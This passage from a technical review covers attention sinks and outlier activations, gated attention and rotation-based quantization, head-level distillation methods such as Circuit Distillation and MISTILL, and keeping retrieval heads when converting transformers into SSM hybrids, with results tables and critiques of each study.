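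Compression also does damage for reasons other than super weights. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) studied replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones. Fine-tuning afterwards restored the super weight of LLaMA-2-7B almost exactly, but a layer without a super weight behaved in the same way. The paper concludes that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient to recover the original activations. Models also differ in how much they depend on one large channel. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the largest channel reduced LLaDA-8B's output to repetition but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only slightly.

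### Giving heads a way to do nothing

If outliers arise because heads cannot switch themselves off, a model that lets them do so should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with two changes to attention. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off what falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax weight + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Gated attention instead multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small added network computes from the token:

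output = sigmoid(G(x)) × ordinary attention output

A gate near zero switches the head off for that token, whatever the head's attention weights are. Bondarenko and colleagues trained models from scratch with each kind of attention, then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits. OPT-125M is a small language model, and ViT is an image classifier. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model and measure | Attention | Before quantization | At 8 bits | Largest activation |
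|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | ordinary | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
| | clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 |
| | gated | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | ordinary | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| | clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63.2 |
| | gated | 15.55 | 16.02 | 8.7 |
| ViT, accuracy | ordinary | 80.75% | 69.24% | 359 |
| | clipped softmax | 80.89% | 79.77% | 73.7 |
| | gated | 81.01% | 79.82% | 79.8 |

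Tests of clipped softmax on BERT support the explanation. Allowing attention weights of exactly zero removed most of the outliers, while allowing weights of exactly one but not exactly zero left them as large as before. But clipped softmax failed on OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. The gate worked on all three models, though its results were weaker at a larger size. In an OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, it reduced perplexity at 8 bits from 990 to 30, still more than twice the value of 12 before quantization.

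Sun and colleagues had similar success with an explicit bias. They gave every attention head one extra key and value, learnt in training and independent of the text, to receive unused attention. A GPT-2 model trained this way performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, brought the gate to a much larger scale. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants on a dense model with 1.7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. In the larger model, a gate on each head's output had these effects:

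| Attention | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on the first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.026 | 58.8% | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on the head's output | 5.761 | 60.8% | 4.8% | 94 |
| The same gate, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.1% | 45.1% | 892 |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 59.2% | 29.7% | 125 |

One strong baseline added four experts, totaling 400 million weights, but lowered perplexity only to 5.964. A simpler gate with a single number per head added just 1.6 million weights and lowered perplexity to 5.792. Gating slowed the model by less than 2%.

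The gate that could not fall below 0.5 is the most informative variant for the theory. It could weaken a head but not switch it off, and both the sink and the large activations remained. It still achieved nearly half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity, so that part of the gain does not come from removing them. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to non-linearity. In an ordinary head, two consecutive matrices are equivalent to one, and a non-linear step between them lets the head compute more. The gate on the values removed most of the large activations but left a substantial sink, which is more evidence that sinks can exist without large activations.

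Gating also helped on long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the 1.7-billion-weight models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8% on a long-text test at that length, and the ordinary model scored 31.7%. At 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on, the gated model scored 79.8% and the ordinary model 79.5%. A sink therefore does little harm until engineers run the model under conditions that differ from those in training.

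Qiu and colleagues describe reaching the 2025 gate through ablation rather than from the theory of sinks. They took apart Switch Heads, a design that uses gates to choose among experts inside attention, and found that most of the benefit remained with only one expert. They then tested gates systematically and looked for the reasons afterwards. They name *Quantizable Transformers* as the closest earlier work. *Quantizable Transformers* had arrived at the gate from an explanation two years earlier, but Qiu and colleagues demonstrated its value at scale.

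Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, and later measurements confirm that gating reduces extreme activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared two versions of Pythia-410M and found that the largest activation was 17,536 without a gate and 378 with one.

### Removing outliers without explaining them

Gates help only if the developer adds them before or during training. For models that are already trained, engineers mostly use methods that ignore what the outliers do. SmoothQuant divides the large activation dimensions by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged. *DFRot* (2024) argues that this only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights.

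Rotation spreads them out instead. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, multiply the hidden state x by a rotation matrix Q and the following weights W by its transpose. The two cancel:

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

One suitable Q is a Hadamard matrix, in which every number is 1/√n or −1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a single value of 60 adds or subtracts 60/64, or about 0.94, in every dimension. No dimension stands out any more, so ordinary values can use most of the 8-bit levels again. The engineer does not need to know which dimension held the outlier.

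QuaRot quantized the weights, activations and cache of LLaMA2-70B to 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests. At 6 and 8 bits, LLaMA-2 models showed no loss with simple rounding and no calibration data. Massive activations are harder to spread out. QuaRot's rotation turns a value of 2,622 into about 41 in every dimension, so the token's whole vector stays large. *DFRot* refines the rotation to handle both massive activations and ordinary outliers.

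These methods are now standard tools. Red Hat's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (2026) shows how to convert Llama 3.1 8B to 8 bits with SmoothQuant and GPTQ, and AMD's *Quantizing with Rotation and SmoothQuant* offers both smoothing and rotation for the same purpose.

Quantizing a finished model, then, does not require explaining its outliers. The best case that an explanation led to an engineering gain is the 2023 gate, which Bondarenko and colleagues derived from their account of idle heads. But they compared it only with ordinary attention under the same 8-bit quantization, not with LLM.int8() or SmoothQuant, and QuaRot did not appear until a year later. Qiu and colleagues measured perplexity, benchmark scores and training stability, but not accuracy after quantization. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without gates, apply QuaRot's rotation to both, and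 compare them after 4-bit quantization.

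## Training a student to copy its teacher's attention heads

Unlike adding gates, choosing what a student imitates in distillation doesn't require changing the model's design. If researchers know which of the teacher's attention heads carry out a task, they could train the student to imitate those heads as well as the teacher's outputs, which might help it learn the task better. To show that knowledge of the heads' function helped, this student has to outperform students trained with logit distillation and with feature-based distillation that copies activations regardless of what they do.

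### What copying activations adds

*A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* tested two ways of copying activations in models that classify small images. It compared each run with one that used logit distillation alone, with the same teacher, training recipe and seed. One method, FitNets, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's activations at one middle layer. FitNets students were less accurate in every comparison, by an average of 1.2 percentage points for ResNets and 0.4 points for MobileNetV2.

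Attention transfer copies only a map of where in the image the activations are strong and, despite its name, involves no attention heads. It lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.25 points on average but raised MobileNetV2's by 0.62. Matching the teacher's maps closely did not guarantee higher accuracy. On a selected set of images, attention transfer brought the widest ResNet student's maps about 32 times closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy was still 0.24 points lower than with logit distillation.

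Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, ran a similar comparison on language models at Google DeepMind. They trained 123-million- and 735-million-parameter students from scratch with a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher, and gave every method the same compute budget. Some students copied the teacher's middle layer while learning from its logits. Others copied the middle layer for the first 1% to 5% of the budget, then switched to logit distillation.

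With the best settings for each method, the two-stage version lowered the smaller student's perplexity from about 20.2 to 20.1 and the larger student's from 13.59 to 13.56. It lowered perplexity at least slightly at every setting and helped most where logit distillation worked badly. It did not consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

Guigon and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier papers reported larger gains. Most of those papers trained each method on the same number of tokens, although copying activations can take more compute per token. Most also studied other kinds of transformer, or training after pre-training. Researchers who introduce a new loss also rarely tune logit distillation as carefully as their own method.

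Copying activations may help more when the student is built from the teacher's own layers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) built students of 9, 18 and 24 layers from the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, students trained to match the teacher's hidden states and logits scored 2 to 3 points higher than students trained to match only its logits. The result covers one task, and the method depends on the student starting with the teacher's layers and vector width.

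Other students trained only on activations have failed too, like the one that scored near chance on MMLU. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) reports a perplexity of 83,248 for students that matched only hidden states, compared with about 18 for students that learnt from the output probabilities. The students that matched hidden states failed even though their training loss fell as expected.

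### Why heads are hard to match

Heads within a layer have no order, so they can't be paired by position the way a student's middle layer can be paired with its teacher's. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) does not match heads for this reason. Heads specialise during training, and those of a student with its own pre-training may specialise differently, so two paired heads are not guaranteed to do the same job. Swift and Psounis suggest that crosscoders, networks that represent two models' activations with shared features, could provide a mapping, but they did not try it.

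Their method, also called KDFP, copies units larger than individual heads. At every layer, it trains the student to match the teacher's combined output from all the heads, its MLP output, and the resulting hidden state. A learned matrix converts the student's vectors to the teacher's width. Interpretability research motivated this choice of units because it attributes different functions to attention and MLPs.

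A Pythia student with 1.4 billion weights averaged 43.6% on nine benchmarks after KDFP, compared with 42.3% after logit distillation and 42.4% before any further training. Logit distillation is therefore a weak baseline in this set-up, since it didn't improve the student. With five times as much training data, KDFP scored 42.6%, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Swift and Psounis chose KDFP's design by its HellaSwag scores, which differed very little between versions. The best version scored 41.60% and a version that matched only outputs scored 41.51%, while the student had scored 41.64% before training.

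A student's attention heads sometimes come to match its teacher's even when no loss term rewards the match. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) found a head in DistilGPT-2 whose attention closely follows that of one head in its teacher, though other important heads had no functional match.

### Circuit Distillation

An engineer who converts a transformer into a recurrent model can keep a few of the original heads, but a smaller student has only its own, which must be trained to behave like the teacher's. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) proposes a way to do this one circuit at a time.

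They used a Llama3 model with 8 billion weights (8B) as the teacher and Llama3 models with 3 billion (3B) and 1 billion (1B) as students. In the first task, entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In the second, theory of mind, it reads a short story and says what a character believes, which may differ from the truth if the character could not see what happened. Other researchers had already studied the circuits for both tasks. The method has three steps:

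1. Find the teacher's circuit. For entity tracking, Wadhwa and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows connections from one component to the next. For theory of mind, they ranked heads by their causal effect on the answers.
2. Pair the heads. They ablated one head at a time in both models and measured accuracy on the task. Each student head was then matched with the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar result.
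3. Train the student's circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of all its heads, and leave the rest of the model frozen. The loss rewards both the teacher's answers and similarity between paired heads.

The third step needs a measure of similarity that works across models. Two heads may produce vectors of different lengths, and even vectors of the same length may use different directions for the same information. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing how each head relates the prompts to one another. For a batch of m prompts, let the rows of X be the student head's outputs and the rows of Y the teacher head's. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the similarity of every pair of prompts according to each head, and

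CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the matrix H, which subtracts averages, has 1 − 1/m on its diagonal and −1/m elsewhere. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a head's outputs or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it.

If a head produced just one number per prompt, CKA would be the squared correlation between the student's numbers and the teacher's. If a student head gives 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, its CKA is 1 with a teacher head that gives 10, 20 and 30, and 0 with one that gives 10, 30 and 10.

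The full loss is

loss = loss on the teacher's answers + 0.5 × Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the pairs. Wadhwa and colleagues compared matched heads with two other uses of the same CKA term. One pairs heads at random. The other aligns the whole attention output of each layer that contains a circuit head with the teacher layer at the same relative depth, so it needs no pairing of heads. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

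| Training | Weights trained | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 3B | Entity tracking, 1B | Theory of mind, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72 | 58 | 68 | 55 |
| Logit distillation | all | 78 | 63 | 76 | 61 |
| Teacher's answers only | circuit heads | 77 | 62 | 73 | 59 |
| Answers and random pairs | circuit heads | 63 | 49 | 58 | 49 |
| Answers and whole layers | circuit heads | 79 | 63 | 74 | 59 |
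| Answers and matched heads | circuit heads | 82 | 65 | 77 | 64 |

The teacher scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind. The matched-heads method gave the best result in every column, even though it changed only a small part of the student and logit distillation changed all of it.

### Whether the mechanism transferred

A student could score higher without solving the task the way its teacher does. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the 1B entity-tracking student had adopted the teacher's method, using prompts it had not seen in training.

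| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between the causal effects of paired heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA in the first row shows that the training worked as intended but little else, because the loss rewards CKA directly. The rise was at least specific to the paired heads, since CKA between the same student heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

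For the second row, the researchers took the three pairs in which the teacher's head is most important for fetching the object's name. They measured how much the student's head attends to that object from the last token of the prompt. The third row is the best evidence because no part of the loss directly rewards what it measures. For this row, the researchers repeated path patching on the trained student to test whether the heads that matter most in the teacher are paired with the heads that matter most in the student. The correlation of 0.55 over 34 pairs means that the student's circuit has become more like the teacher's but is not a copy of it.

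### How much the pairing explains

The same measurements suggest that the pairing had not matched heads that already did corresponding jobs. Before training, the causal effects of paired heads had a correlation of only 0.18, and paired heads were hardly more alike in CKA than unpaired ones. Training then made the paired heads more similar.

One reason may be that the pairing uses a single number per head. One head might find the right box and another might fetch its contents, yet ablating either could lower accuracy by the same amount. The formula has a further weakness. Wadhwa and colleagues subtract both ablated accuracies from the student's normal accuracy, which then cancels out, so that

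distance = |teacher's accuracy without its head − student's accuracy without its head|

The intact teacher scores 85% on entity tracking and the intact 3B student 72%. A student head whose removal makes no difference therefore matches a teacher head only if removing the teacher head lowers the teacher's accuracy by 13 points. If no teacher head has that large an effect, nearly every student head is matched to the teacher's most important head. Matching heads by the drop from each model's own intact accuracy would avoid this.

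Random pairing is a weak control because it left the 3B student nine points worse at entity tracking than before training, so a method can beat it without improving the student. Whole-layer alignment is a much better control, since it trains the same weights with the same kind of loss and leaves out only the pairing of heads. In the 3B student, matched heads beat whole-layer alignment by three points on entity tracking, which is statistically significant (p = 0.004), and by two points on theory of mind, which is not (p = 0.19). Both differences were significant for the 1B student (p = 0.031 and 0.042), though less clearly than the entity-tracking difference in the 3B student.

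These tests account for random variation in the choice of test questions but not in training, and the paper gives only one score per method. Some scores also differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, logit distillation of the 3B student scores 63% on theory of mind in one and 64% in the other, which matters when the best method scores 65%. All the runs used the same learning rate, so Guigon and colleagues' warning about untuned baselines applies here too.

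The strongest plain baseline appears only in the appendix. Wadhwa and colleagues had prepared the teachers by fine-tuning the 8B model on arithmetic problems for entity tracking, because earlier research had found that this helps, and on general instructions for theory of mind. When they fine-tuned the 3B model directly on the same data, it scored 83% on entity tracking and 66% on theory of mind, one point above Circuit Distillation on each, so an engineer with that data could skip the teacher and the circuit. The 1B results favour Circuit Distillation more. Direct fine-tuning matched it on entity tracking, at 77%, but scored 58% on theory of mind, against 64% for Circuit Distillation.

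Wadhwa and colleagues recommend standard distillation for anyone who wants a generally capable small model. They see their method as a way to add one well-understood skill, perhaps to a student already trained by standard distillation. The method requires access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Their experiments measure only the two target tasks, so they don't show whether training the circuit heads harms other abilities.

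### Teaching a student where to look

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) presents MISTILL, a method that teaches the student which parts of the text to attend to at the moments when the teacher makes a decision, without pairing heads.

The task is to read a hospital's summary of a patient's stay and list the right diagnosis codes. A code such as N18.9 starts with a letter for a broad clinical area, and later characters narrow it down. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, writes each character as a separate token, so each step in choosing a code happens at an identifiable token. Saha Roy focuses mostly on what the paper calls contrastive decisions, where a code first differs from a similar one the model has already mentioned. If the model has written N18.1 in its reasoning and now writes N18.9, the contrastive decision is the 9.

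To measure how much of a decision a set of heads carries, Saha Roy uses a margin, which is the logit of the token the model wrote minus a combined score for its competitors. The test takes a second patient's summary, in which the model made a different choice, and copies in the heads' outputs from the first. The result is

recovery = (margin with these heads copied − margin with none copied) / (margin with all heads copied − margin with none copied)

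If the margin is −8 with no heads copied, 6 with all heads copied and 2.8 with 40 chosen heads copied, those 40 recover (2.8 + 8) / (6 + 8), or 0.77, of the decision. In the teacher, eight of the 1,600 heads recovered 0.67 of the choice of first letter, while eight random heads recovered none of it.

MISTILL starts from chain-of-thought distillation, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. At every decision token it adds

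extra loss = KL(teacher's attention ‖ student's attention) + (mₛcₛ − mₜcₜ)²

The first term uses a weighted average of attention over each model's own 40 most important heads. Saha Roy sums this attention over stretches of text, such as one line of the code list, 32 words of the patient's summary or one sentence of reasoning. The two models can therefore be compared without pairing individual heads, even if they have different heads and tokenize text differently. The second term links attention to the decision. In it, m is the share of attention on the text most relevant to the choice, c is the heads' direct contribution to the margin, and s and t stand for student and teacher.

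### What changed in the student

Saha Roy trained two students on 493 summaries and tested them on 150 others. After training, Saha Roy ranked each student's heads again and measured how much of the contrastive decisions that student's top 40 heads recovered. The table also gives micro-F1, a task score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the student's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes it found. Precision refers to the weights during training. With 16 bits, rounding erases many small updates, so students learn less from the same data.

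| Student | Training | Precision | Recovery by own heads | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | none | – | 0.416 | 0.003 |
| | chain-of-thought distillation | 16-bit | 0.476 | 0.055 |
| | chain-of-thought distillation | 32-bit | 0.532 | 0.130 |
| | MISTILL | 16-bit | 0.771 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | – | 0.788 | 0.104 |
| | chain-of-thought distillation | 16-bit | 0.839 | 0.143 |
| | chain-of-thought distillation | 32-bit | 0.859 | 0.187 |
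| | MISTILL | 16-bit | 0.872 | 0.149 |
| | MISTILL, with a smaller weight on the extra loss | 32-bit | 0.894 | 0.176 |

Recovery rose substantially in SmolLM3-3B, which is from a different model family than the teacher. MISTILL beat 16-bit chain-of-thought distillation on 130 of the 150 summaries. In Qwen3-4B, whose heads already carried most of the decision, the gain over the same baseline was small but appeared with every seed. The effect is narrow, since Qwen3-4B's heads recovered slightly less after MISTILL than after chain-of-thought distillation at the same precision for ordinary characters of a code, where no similar code came earlier.

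MISTILL and chain-of-thought distillation show no detectable difference in task scores when both use the same precision and the weight on MISTILL's extra loss is chosen for that precision. This doesn't establish that they perform equally, since the 95% interval for the difference between the 32-bit Qwen students runs from 0.028 in favour of chain-of-thought distillation to 0.002 in favour of MISTILL. With the weight that had worked best at 16 bits, the 32-bit MISTILL student did measurably worse, at 0.165.

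All these students do poorly at the task. Submitting the top 20 suggestions from the search tool that shortens their code list would score 0.217. The SmolLM3-3B student whose recovery was 0.771 gave a readable answer for only 29% of the summaries.

MISTILL's controls are more informative than Circuit Distillation's because they change one part of the method at a time. Applying the loss at random positions in the text lowered SmolLM3-3B's recovery to 0.304, below its value before training. Building the target from teacher heads not selected for importance resulted in recovery between 0.407 and 0.464, so the choice of teacher heads mattered for this student.

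Applying the loss to 40 random student heads gave 0.585, but applying it to the 40 that most opposed the decision gave about 0.84, at least as much as the top 40. Saha Roy found that the gain ended up in much the same top heads whichever heads the loss had acted on. In two further experiments, on question answering and programming, Saha Roy detected no gain in recovery over chain-of-thought distillation, and a version with random heads recovered more than MISTILL.

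### Why a student with the same score can count as a success

Saha Roy aimed to make the student's decisions easier to examine without lowering its task score, not to raise the score. If 40 known heads account for most of a decision, someone who wants to know why the student wrote N18.9 instead of N18.1 can start with what those heads attend to, whereas a decision spread over hundreds of heads offers no obvious place to start. MISTILL combines the two uses of interpretability in an unusual way, because it uses an explanation of the teacher to change how the student learns, with the aim of better diagnosing the student's decisions later. Recovery is a sensible measure of that aim, but it is an interpretability score, and a hospital would not notice an improvement in it.

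A reviewer would also want the heads to attend to the evidence for each code. Saha Roy checked this on two collections of medical documents in which human coders had marked that evidence. Just before the first letter of a code, the relevant heads of MISTILL students put 3.9% of their attention on the marked evidence in one collection and 2.7% in the other, compared with 2.0% and 1.7% after chain-of-thought distillation. In nearly every document, attention to the evidence relative to the rest of the text was also higher in the MISTILL students.

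The student's attention to the evidence did not make its decisions depend on that evidence much more. When Saha Roy deleted the marked passages, the student lost only 1.4% more of its margin for the chosen first letter than the comparison student did in one collection, and no detectable extra amount in the other. A pre-registered test on 33 cases with reversed evidence found no improvement in how well the student's decisions followed the change. With so few cases, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it is the closest to what a reviewer needs.

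For now, such a student is most useful to researchers who want to trace a decision and test what drives it, because it gives them a short list of heads to ablate or patch and a record of what those heads attend to. A hospital could not yet present that record as the reason for a code, because the student might have written the same code without the evidence. A study could test the method's value directly by checking whether reviewers who can inspect the heads catch more wrong codes than reviewers who see only the student's written reasoning.

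## Keeping the retrieval heads when a transformer is converted

An engineer can keep a few of the teacher's heads and replace the rest with components that need less memory, rather than training a student's heads to behave like the teacher's, as Circuit Distillation does. How well the student works then depends on which heads are kept, and research on how models look up details in their context suggests which ones to keep.

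### A cache that grows and a state that does not

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, while its cache grows in proportion to the length. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 16 layers of 32 heads. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, which leaves 128 sets to store. For every token, each set holds a key and a value of 64 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number:

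128 × 64 × 2 × 2 bytes = 32,768 bytes per token

A text of 4,096 tokens therefore needs 134 MB of cache, and one of 131,072 tokens needs 4.3 GB, more than the model's weights.

State-space models (SSMs), such as Mamba, have no such cache. Each SSM head keeps a state, a table of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at every token:

new state = A × old state + B × input

The head computes its output from the new state. If all 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B were SSM heads with a state of 64 × 64 numbers, their states would take up 4.2 MB however long the text was, as much as the cache for 128 tokens. But a state of fixed size has to compress everything the model has read. SSMs match transformers on many tests of knowledge but do worse when a task needs an exact detail from earlier in the text, such as a phone number. Hybrid models therefore combine SSM heads with some attention.

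### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Retrieval heads are attention heads that fetch details from the context. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, argue that retrieval takes two kinds of head working in sequence. Suppose a prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84", one per line, and then asks for the value of "scallops". A gather head collects each line's content into the vector of the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head, working from the end of the prompt, attends to these line breaks, gives most weight to the one whose vector matches the question, and copies the value from there. Multiple-choice questions work the same way, with one vector summarizing each option.

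Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B one by one. Scores on six knowledge tests fell steadily, but the score on MMLU, where the model must name the letter of the right option, held up until they removed layer 17, when it collapsed. They then kept only the layers up to 17 and found that the model also needed layer 16. They removed every head in these two layers except one gather head in layer 16 and one aggregate head in layer 17, and the model scored 66% on MMLU. When they removed either of these heads too, it did no better than guessing on MMLU, while its knowledge scores stayed at 39%.

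A single head matters this much only because the pruned model has no substitutes for it. In the intact model, accuracy with 20 pairs to search fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Disabling the 20 most important retrieval heads, out of 1,024, lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 38.1% but the knowledge average only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

To connect these heads to the weakness of SSMs, Bick and colleagues trained a separate SSM layer to imitate each attention layer of Llama, then assembled the layers into one model. This model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then put back one original attention layer at a time. Restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%, while most of the other layers, which served as controls, made little difference or did harm. Restoring a single aggregate head in layer 17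 raised MMLU to 44%, and a second head accounted for the rest of the gain, so two heads closed half the gap with Llama. The gap was unusually wide because the assembled model had not yet been trained as a whole. A fully trained SSM student of the same teacher scored 60.7%.

### Retrieval-Aware Distillation

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, turned the finding into a method with four steps:

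1. Set one head of the teacher to zero at a time, measure accuracy on the task of looking up pairs, and rank the heads by the damage.
2. Keep the top heads with their weights, and replace all the others with SSM heads. Rescale the attention heads' outputs to the same average and spread as the SSM heads' outputs, so that the layer can combine them.
3. Train the new parts of each layer to reproduce the output of the teacher's layer.
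4. Train the whole student with logit distillation.

Training used 12 billion tokens, half educational web text and half mathematics. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B as percentages. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages. The last two columns give the student's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests and six knowledge tests, respectively, as a share of the teacher's.

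| Attention heads kept | Looking up pairs | SWDE | GSM8K | MMLU | Retrieval, share of teacher | Knowledge, share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 39.2 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 42.1 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| 40 | 99.4 | 71.1 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 95.4 | 100.8 |
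| 512 (all) | 99.4 | 75.3 | 35.8 | 45.0 | 98.2 | 103.0 |
| Teacher | 99.3 | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 100 | 100 |

Keeping ten of the 512 heads (2%) recovered 95% of the teacher's retrieval performance, and keeping more added little. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the teacher, ten of 336 heads recovered 96.4%. The row with all 512 heads is a useful control because that student is still a complete transformer and underwent the same distillation.

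The retrieval average somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because one of its five tests is the task that Bick and colleagues used to rank the heads. Without that test, keeping ten heads still raises the Llama student from 66% of the teacher's score to 93%, and the Qwen student from 67% to 95%.

The students relied on some SSM heads for retrieval, as well as on the attention heads they kept. Bick and colleagues ablated the heads of the student with 20 attention heads one at a time. Eleven of the attention heads were crucial for looking up pairs, compared with five of the 492 SSM heads, but removing one of those five SSM heads cut accuracy to 1.6%.

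### How much memory it saves

An SSM that no longer has to store details for later should work with a smaller state. Bick and colleagues tested this on the student with 20 attention heads. The student kept 95.8% of the teacher's retrieval performance with a state size of 64, 90.0% with 8, and 81.0% with 4. Its knowledge scores hardly changed.

They report that the finished hybrid needs five to six times less memory than comparable hybrids. That figure assumes ten attention heads and a state size of 8, a combination they did not test. The table applies their memory formula to both this combination and the students they tested, for a text of 4,096 tokens.

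| Student | Retrieval, share of teacher | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in half the layers | 99.7% | 69 MB |
| Attention in a quarter of the layers | 89–98% | 36 MB |
| 20 heads, state of 8 | 90.0% | 21 MB |
| 10 heads, state of 64 | 95.0% | 15 MB |
| 10 heads, state of 8 | not tested | 11 MB |

Even the untested combination cuts memory by a factor of 6.3 only when compared with the hybrid that has attention in half its layers. Compared with the hybrid that has attention in a quarter, it cuts memory by a factor of 3.3, and the ten-head student that reached 95% cuts it by about 2.5. Memory falls much less than the number of heads, which drops from 128 to 10, because the 128 heads share 32 sets of keys and values. The size of the state matters more on very short texts, and at 128 tokens the untested combination needs a fifth as much memory as either hybrid.

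### Evenly spaced layers and random heads

Bick and colleagues compared their method with two ways of spacing attention layers evenly. One fixes the layers from the start, and the other converts layers in stages, keeping attention in half of them, then a quarter, then an eighth. With four fixed attention layers out of 16, the student kept 89.3% to 98.3% of the teacher's retrieval performance, depending on where the spacing started. Three of these five placements beat the ten-head student, but they used 128 heads. With three layers the range was 82.1% to 95.5%, and the best placement happened to include the layers of the two top-ranked heads.

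None of these comparisons keeps ten heads chosen at random or by another score, so a different ten might have done nearly as well. The ranking clearly separates only the first few heads. Ablating the top head left the teacher with 6.1% accuracy on the ranking task, while ablating the tenth left 15.0% and the fortieth 18.1%.

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a random control for a similar conversion, though with far more heads. They kept a quarter of the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B as attention and converted the rest to another recurrent design. To rank the heads, they replaced the number a prompt asks for with a different one and used activation patching to measure how much each head contributes to the answer. They also traced which earlier heads feed the important ones. The tests hide one or more facts in a long text and ask for one of them. Qwen3-1.7B was built for texts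 of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Choice of attention heads | One fact, up to 32,000 tokens | One fact, longer texts | Several facts, up to 32,000 tokens | Several facts, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% | 27.4% | 13.7% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% | 17.4% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Top-ranked within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 35.1% | 16.0% |
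| Top-ranked across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |

Ranking heads across the whole model beat every uninformed choice of heads, by at least 11.6 points on the tests with one fact. Much of the gain comes from putting attention in the right layers. When every layer had to keep the same number of heads, ranking helped on texts of ordinary length but not on longer ones. Tan and colleagues also computed the ranking on shorter versions of the same five retrieval tasks they used for evaluation, which gave it a data advantage.

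Choosing heads by rank alone became less reliable as fewer were kept. Keeping only the top-ranked eighth gave a score of 58.1% on longer texts with one fact. Requiring at least one attention head in every layer, and filling the remaining places by rank, raised this to 81.0%. Rating heads one at a time cannot show that leaving a layer without any attention is a problem.

### Whether it matters what the heads do

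Retrieval-Aware Distillation does not use the distinction between gathering and aggregating. It keeps both kinds of head because removing them hurts performance on one task, and an engineer could run that ablation without knowing what each kind does. The method does need a well-chosen task, but researchers already knew from tests and theory that SSMs are poor at exact recall. The 2025 study did add a reason to expect that very few heads would be enough. Researchers had usually kept whole layers and had not explored that possibility.

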